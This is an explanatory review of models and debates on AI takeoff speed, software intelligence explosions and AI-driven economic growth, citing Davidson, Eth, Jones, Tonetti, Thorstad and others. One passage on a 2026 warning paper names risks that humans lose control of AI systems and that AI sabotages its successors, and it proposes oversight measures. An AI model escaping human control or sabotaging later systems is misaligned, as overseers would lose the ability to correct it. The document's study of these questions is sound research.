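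As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms. People move to the tasks that remain, which still hold back the total. Even so, this partial automation speeds up research, better chips and algorithms raise effective compute further, and AI then takes over the next group of tasks. Profits from the early systems also attract more investment. The feedback thus starts well before AI can do everything. Dividing the gap by the average speed gives the length of takeoff:

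| Scenario | Gap in effective compute | Growth in effective compute | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold a year | about 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold a year | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100-million-fold | about 3-fold a year | about 16 years |

The median depends more on the size of the gap than on the feedback. If effective compute grew at the tenfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, with no further acceleration, crossing the gap would take three and a half years. But the gap is very hard to estimate, because nobody can measure what it takes to automate every task before someone has done it. Davidson's range for it runs from a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred million. He built no jumps into his model, so it shows how fast a continuous takeoff could be, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be continuous.

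### What language models have shown so far

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks the predictions from the 2008 debate and its sequels against the rise of deep learning, and scores Hanson slightly higher. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they could hardly share knowledge or improvements. Developers instead converged on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and developers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights.

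Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power developers would need. In 2008 he guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer of the time. But the compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and much of the progress in AI depended on that growth. Progress has also come more from many small improvements than from the handful of deep insights he expected.

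Hanson did worse on how people would build AI. He thought Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was promising, and considered brain emulations slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. Yudkowsky was right about both. Yudkowsky also claims that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, supports him because one simple system learned to do many different things, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction of this in the debate. Evidence on the value of accumulated human knowledge is mixed, since AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, while language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

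The record so far mostly favours continuous progress. Language models have improved through a long series of better systems from competing companies, and no single project has left the others far behind. But people still direct most of the research, and Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens after AI can take over that work, so steady progress beforehand is only weak evidence against it.

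Economic growth fits Christiano's picture less well. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, yet world output still grows by only about 3% a year. If AI that can do nearly everything arrives within a few years, there may not be time for a four-year doubling of output first, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly.

### When continuous change is still sudden

Even a takeoff that meets Christiano's definition could leave governments little time. He expects it to last only a few years and warns that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepare. Hanson's version might be faster. He calculates that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. Two years later it might have grown a millionfold.

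*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff may also finish sooner than a sudden one, because useful early systems help build the later ones. If nothing useful exists until the final breakthrough, developers have to reach it without that help.

Smooth progress does not guarantee that competitors stay level. If effective compute grows 20-fold a year, a project six months ahead has about 4.5 times as much as its closest rival. At 100-fold a year, it has ten times as much. Hanson's argument that innovations spread is reassuring only if they spread faster than the leader improves. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* adds that high fixed costs might leave only a few projects able to compete.

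## The case that automated AI research could run away on software alone

### Better software on the same chips

Davidson's 2023 model relied on bigger budgets and better chips as well as better algorithms. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth for Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, argues that once AI can do every task in AI research, progress could keep accelerating on existing hardware. Their definition of software includes algorithms, training methods, data, and the code that lets a model use tools or work in steps.

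A company can put an improved AI to work on the next round of software research almost immediately. It would not have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build and which sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite as a source of delay. This also matters for regulation, because many proposals for governing AI depend on tracking chips. Regulators would learn little that way if a company's AI became far more capable without any new chips.

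Better software speeds up research much as faster computers do in the simple model, except that it adds researchers instead of making each one faster. Eth and Davidson find the same tipping point. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows if it takes more.

### From Jones's law to the returns to research

The usual mathematical version starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

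Ȧ = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software. Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, another way of writing d*A*/d*t*.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have to coordinate.
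- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/*A* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% every time *A* doubles. In Jones's theory, technology keeps growing at a steady rate only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

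AI researchers differ from human ones because they run on the software they improve. Let *C* be the compute available for running them, and let *A* be the amount of research work that each unit of compute can do. Then AI labour is *L* = *C* × *A*, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

Ȧ/*A* = δ(*CA*)^λ *A*^(−β) = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

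Since *C* is fixed, whether growth accelerates depends only on the exponent λ − β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

This ratio is the returns to research. Under Jones's law, if the number of researchers grows steadily, software efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast, so it doubles *r* times each time research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore try to estimate *r* from the history of human research, before AI has taken over the work. Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, but they are not confident.

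Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both versions pass 1 when λ equals β, but their values otherwise differ. The table compares two cases, with time in units of the first doubling.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* as λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Ord's *r* | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling | 7% less than the last | 7% more than the last |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 | 14 |
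| Time for all doublings | 15 | No limit |

If the first doubling took a month, growth in the first case would reach infinity after 15 months. The two cases differ less at the start. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient in seven and a half months in the first case and 14 months in the second. The pace at the moment of full automation can therefore matter as much as whether *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Progress slows from then on, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined.

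No technology can improve forever on fixed hardware, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this to happen just above human level. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI to automate its own research will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be room for more efficient learning. They add that the earlier full automation arrives, the more likely an explosion is, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy improvements.

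### The size of the first AI workforce

Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a leading model could probably be run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that such a workforce might make software efficiency double every one or two months, instead of about every six.

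Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies now employ only thousands.

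This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than current models. It also counts all the output OpenAI's chips could generate, so the company could use the whole workforce only if it stopped serving customers. But even 1% of the 20 million would be 200,000 researchers.

The computing power needed to run the first such AI could make a bigger difference. Recent models do better when they think for longer, and Eth and Davidson accept that the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect better software to reduce the computing power needed soon afterwards, so the huge workforce might arrive some time after full automation.

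It is also uncertain how much millions of extra researchers would achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, which suggests that adding many more would speed it up. But they acknowledge that economists have checked equations like Jones's only against growth of a few percent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

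### Can more copies replace better ones?

In the equation *L* = *C* × *A*, a more intelligent AI counts as a larger number of ordinary ones. Eth and Davidson accept this simplification and say that software has "doubled" when an improvement raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Ord thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful than becoming cheaper to run.

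Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single number. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a large set of tasks. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform.

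An explosion then requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, with less available for each. There are now two returns to research, and both must be above 1:

*r*(efficiency) = λη/β

*r*(capability) = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and lies between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the first formula reduces to the standard *r*, so the standard model covers only half of the requirement.

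Tadepalli's model also strengthens the argument by dropping Eth and Davidson's starting assumption of full automation. In it, AI never automates the last few tasks, but growth can still accelerate without end if the human share shrinks fast enough. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulation runs, and efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of them. The 49% covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, since the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

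### How large the explosion might be

An acceleration could be real but brief. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate how much progress would follow full automation before software reached its limits. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and that its stock of chips stays the same. Three inputs largely determine the results:

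| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past research on image recognition, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |

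The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers get in one another's way and have to share the same compute for experiments. Five AI researchers in one survey guessed that overall AI progress would be two to 20 times as fast, with an average of five. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a fivefold speed-up overall corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software alone. Most of their other methods gave higher figures. They chose an eightfold speed-up as a cautious median, partly because weaker AIs would already have found many of the easy improvements.

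They start with an estimate of 1.4 for *r*, based on image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2 because compute would no longer be growing and easy improvements would be running out.

The most speculative input is how much room there is for improvement. They estimate that the first AI to automate research would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human uses in a lifetime of learning. They then consider how far human learning falls short of the best possible. By their count, the brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far below the roughly 20 tokens per weight at which language models learn most efficiently. They combined this shortfall with other inefficiencies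 and got a gap of between 10^4 and 10^14. They then lowered the upper figure to 10^10, because 10^14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice.

A fourth, less important input sets how much it helps to add researchers in parallel. Running the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges gave the following probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
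|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. The simulation holds chips fixed, so gains that would normally come partly from more compute must all come from software, and three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%.

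With the median inputs, the feedback is weak. At first, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speed-up.

The model's inputs rest largely on judgement, so its probabilities do too. The range for *r* alone implies a 58% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial speed-up. If Davidson and Houlden had left out their last adjustment and used a median of 1.7 with the same spread, the chance would have been 74%. With a median of 0.9, it would have been 45%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would trust its results to one significant figure at most.

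The simulation is more useful for showing which assumptions a forecast of rapid progress requires. To get ten years of progress in one year, software must start very far from its limits, and returns must stay high until AI gets close to them. Getting thirty years of progress in one year would take either efficiency gains of about 10^30 or an entirely new approach to AI.

### The 2026 warning

In September 2026 the argument gained much more prominent supporters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the economist Anton Korinek; and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*,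 reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Davidson and Eth are co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their work, but it does show that senior scientists at the companies trying to automate AI research take the possibility seriously.

Chan and colleagues describe the same feedback loop, in which AI enlarges the research workforce, which then builds better AI. They argue that once research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand this workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If *r* stayed at the level that recent studies suggest and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about 17 months.

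That calculation uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of progress. In Jones's law, λ is normally at most 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23, so the conclusion still holds but the acceleration is slower.

The paper grants that four frictions could weaken or stop the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** Ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. The authors think AI could overcome this, but on limited data and simplified models.
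- **Compute and data.** Researchers need both to test ideas and train models, and the evidence on whether shortages would stop the loop is mixed. AI research has the advantage that an AI can often test a change quickly, while biology depends more on slow experiments.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Theoretical work by Davidson and others suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome them. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.
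- **Slow processes.** Training runs can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how far developers could shorten or avoid them.

The authors conclude that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence but not certain. Relying on work by Cunningham and colleagues, they judge that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

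They expect an explosion to bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, but they also describe three dangers. New threats could arrive faster than defences, since a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. As humans became less involved in building AI systems, they could lose control of them. And a state or company with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one, which would weaken the checks that now limit its power.

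Governments would struggle to see this coming because companies use their most advanced AI internally first. Chan and colleagues therefore urge governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving, and placing independent auditors inside some companies. They also want governments to develop ways to slow or pause automated research. Eth and Davidson had already suggested that companies could promise not to let AI push software progress beyond a set limit, such as five times its recent pace, until they had strong security, safeguards against AI sabotaging its successors, and outside oversight. Such measures would have to be ready in advance because an explosion could be over before legislators finished debating them.

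## The case that acceleration must run through the whole economy

Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed and look only at AI research. Economists model the whole economy instead when they doubt that software alone is enough.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

The standard model comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which treats AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago. As in Davidson's later model, machines gradually take over tasks while people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks people still do limit output.

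Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, the amounts of each task that get done:

output = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

If people do one unit of each task, output is 1. If the economy then gets unlimited amounts of nine of the ten tasks, their terms fall to zero and output rises to 10 / (1/1) = 10. Further progress on those nine tasks adds nothing. If everyone who used to do them moves to the tenth task, the economy gets ten units of it and output reaches 100, a huge but finite gain.

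The size of the gain depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Output if the displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times as high | 27 times as high |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

This limits how high output can go, but not how fast it gets there. A 27-fold rise means growth of about 12% a year over thirty years, or almost 40% a year over ten. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out a decade of explosive economic growth.

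Aghion and colleagues connect their model to "Baumol's cost disease". When an industry improves quickly, its products become so cheap that its share of the economy often shrinks, as happened with farming. Industries that are hard to improve then make up more of the economy and hold back growth. The same effect appears in computing. Charles Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors, showed in slides from May 2026 that information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American output since 1985, despite enormous gains in computing power.

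### What explosive growth requires

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the model can produce exponential growth at a steady rate, even as the economy approaches full automation. A fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has much the same effect as a growing workforce.

Full automation changes this. If machines make all goods, output equals technology, *A*, times capital, and reinvested output builds more machines without any need for more workers. The growth rate is then:

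growth = *g* + *sA* − *d*

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the share of output invested, and *d* is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 5% a year. If it yields $1.60, the economy grows by 29%. But at 2% a year, technology takes about 70 years to improve fourfold, so automating factories would bring explosive growth soon only if research also sped up.

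Aghion and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which machines do all research while people still make the goods. New ideas then arrive at a rate proportional to capital times *A*^φ, where φ equals 1 − β in Jones's law. Growth becomes singular if φ is above zero. But Jones later used a φ of −2 in work with Christopher Tonetti, based on earlier estimates for the economy. That corresponds to an *r* of only about a third, and growth in the model then slows. If machines also made all the goods, growth would become singular even with a φ of −2. This illustrates the economists' argument that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself in research alone can become explosive once it includes production.

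These results assume that σ is below 1. If it were exactly 1, singular growth could occur without complete automation. If it were above 1, accumulating capital could cause growth to explode even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues therefore consider a σ below 1 the natural assumption.

### From software to chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the wider process into three feedback loops. AI can write better software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chips. All three increase effective compute, but each has a different delay:

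| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

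Forethought expects AI to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on it themselves. Chip research depends more on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

The slower loops have stronger returns. Historically, each doubling of spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although part of that spending went on equipment. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, unless raw materials run short. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These odds are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

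A weak software loop would therefore delay an intelligence explosion but might not prevent it. In one scenario, AI progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace while robots and factories multiply, and only later reaches doubling times of months or less. In another, software very quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until better chips and more factories become available.

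### The network model

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explained these odds without equations. The economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden have since published a mathematical model with Davidson and Korinek. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps design chips.

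The model has two kinds of feedback. The technological loop runs from one research sector to another. The economic loop runs through output, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

A much simpler example than their network shows why the loops add up. Let research effort be the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on chips. Suppose that each doubling of effort leads to:

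- 0.6 doublings of software efficiency
- 0.3 doublings of chip performance per dollar
- 0.2 doublings of spending, because output rises

Each number is well below 1, so none of these loops could accelerate on its own. But the three multiply one another's effects, so one doubling of effort leads to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 further doublings, and growth accelerates. Without the economic loop, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow. If the true value of *r* for software were 0.6, Eth and Davidson's argument would fail, but a wider explosion would still be possible.

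Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

The simulation thus starts from complete automation of software research, the condition that sceptics doubt most, so its six years are not a forecast from today. It also extends trends in AI progress far beyond the observed range. Six years is enough time for only a few successive rounds of factory building, unless AI greatly shortens construction. Cunningham and colleagues leave it to future research to measure the threshold with economic feedback included.

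The 5% would also matter much less with strong bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the 2017 model, calculates how much a field of research speeds up when its machines improve. Each 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1% times their share of the field's spending. With bottlenecks, that share can't exceed the share of tasks that machines do. If they do 5% of the tasks, even a tenfold improvement speeds up the field by at most about 12%. The other tasks still hold progress back, as when a new cancer drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people.

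Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. So a fixed 5% would probably not be enough in an economy with strong bottlenecks, where the main question is how fast AI automates more tasks.

### Weak links and the record since 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that speed from American data for 1950 to 2023. It calls the tasks that limit output "weak links" and sets σ at 0.3. No official statistics record how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, the share of tasks left to people in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, an average decline of about 1.7% a year.

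Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti first use the weak-links model to estimate how much output would rise if AI made some tasks free today. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by only about 1% if it were 0.3. Unlimited amounts of all the work people do at computers, about a third of GDP, would raise output by just under a fifth. These figures exclude new discoveries and anything the displaced workers might produce in other jobs. If those workers all moved to manual jobs, doubling the number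 of people doing them, the gain from free computer work would be closer to half.

Their full model includes discoveries. Automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They simulate one future in which the economy continues its past pattern and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | Past pattern continues | Everything improves like computers |
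|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual result | Growth approaches 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the slower future, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever makes almost no visible difference for the next 75 years. It matters much sooner in the faster future, because income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. Charles Jones's slides give a newer version of the faster simulation, with growth of 13% in 2040. Both versions start in 2020 with growth at more than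 twice its historical rate, so if the break from that rate began only now, the dates would be several years later.

The measure Φ has the same role for the whole economy as *r* has for software. A 1% rise in output pays for research and machines that eventually raise output per person by a further Φ%, so growth becomes singular if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti relate it to the data by a rough formula:

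Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × yearly automation rate) / 3%

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, 3% is the economic growth rate, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). Φ equals 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%, just above the estimated 1.7%. The historical record was measured by asking a chatbot, and it can't show which side of the threshold the economy is on.

But crossing the threshold might make little practical difference. With growth of 2% a year and a Φ of 1.05, a simplified version of the model takes about a thousand years to reach infinity. With the computer industry's numbers, it takes 23 years in the simplified version and about 40 in the full simulation. The delay occurs because the economy has to automate its weak links before growth can explode.

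The historical estimates are also fragile. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate twofold, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The direction of the model's argument is more convincing than its dates. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a few that are hard to automate can delay an explosion for decades. But we can't use the model to predict how hard those tasks will be for AI.

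### Will AI follow the old pattern?

Supporters of the weak-links view point out that earlier computing breakthroughs changed economic growth little. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. Jones allows that inventions like the computer may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while.

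In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. One reply is that past machines were specialised. A combine harvester can't take over the next job on the farm, so engineers had to invent a new machine for nearly every task. A general-purpose AI with a capable robot body could take over many remaining tasks at once, which would break the trend that Jones and Tonetti measured.

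Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers by about 2030, and thinks energy and other physical inputs will then replace human labour as the main limit on growth. The argument keeps Jones and Tonetti's equations but changes the automation rate. The evidence for that change is weaker for physical work than for computer work. The post relies on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and assumes that the same trend will hold for robots.

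The broadest review of the question, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asks whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They find three reasons to think so:

- **Increasing returns.** Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output with existing technology. The extra workers also produce new ideas, so output more than doubles. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can build more workers and repeat the process.
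- **A fast-growing workforce.** People take decades to raise and educate, while companies can add AI workers as quickly as they can obtain the hardware to run them.
- **Rapid automation.** Even a one-time gain in output means very fast growth if it arrives within a few years, as in the example with 27-fold higher output.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh these arguments against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the possibility of slow automation. They conclude that none rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident in it. They are unsure about the effects of regulation, the pace of automation, how much superhuman abilities would be worth economically, and how quickly the economy could obtain more land, energy and capital.

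Forethought partly answers the objection about scarce resources by noting that innovation has historically more than made up for raw materials becoming harder to extract. But that record comes from a world economy growing by a few percent a year. At 30% a year, output grows almost 14-fold in a decade, and mines, power stations and factories would have to keep up or become far more efficient. Regulation is harder to model because it depends on what governments choose to do once growth begins to accelerate.

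Epoch AI built a simulation, *GATE* (2025), that lets people test many of these assumptions together. It links a model of AI development, driven by compute and algorithms, to models of automation and economic growth. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and allows more investment. GATE calculates how much people invest rather than assuming it, and makes rapid expansion of capital costly. Users can change the settings in an online version. Because GATE covers a wide range of possible futures, it is better for finding which assumptions matter than for settling which are true.

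The dangers of AI could arrive quickly even if output grows slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its risks. Nearly all the economy's links must improve before growth can take off, but damage to a single one can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab, long before AI has automated the rest of the economy.

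## The case for slow change over decades

Slow economic growth is compatible with very fast progress in AI. Some sceptics doubt that progress, while others accept much of it but expect the world to change slowly. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that AI capability would keep accelerating. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that society would absorb AI quickly, however capable it became. The AI researchers Toby Walsh and François Chollet questioned whether intelligence is the kind of quantity that can explode. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an AI company might build a superhuman system within a year, but hospitals and courts might take decades to use it.

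### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad disputes the strong hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity about three days later. Thorstad points out that growth can accelerate for a long time and then stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues modelled world population with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

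Because sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict it. The more they predict, the heavier that burden is. In their reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also takes a middle position. It describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but says self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

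Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers had to increase their research effort about 18-fold to keep doubling chip capacity every two years.

Models of a software explosion already include this effect, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. This is consistent with Forethought's estimate that each doubling of hardware research effort yields roughly five doublings of capacity. If AI running on the chips did the research, and doubling capacity doubled research effort, progress would accelerate sharply.

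Much therefore depends on another of Thorstad's arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

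Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, as Ord's point about chess ratings shows. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and a year later METR published one, the time horizon. It doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so the time horizon has grown roughly as the square root of effective compute. Performance lagged behind the inputs, as Thorstad says, but by much less than in chess.

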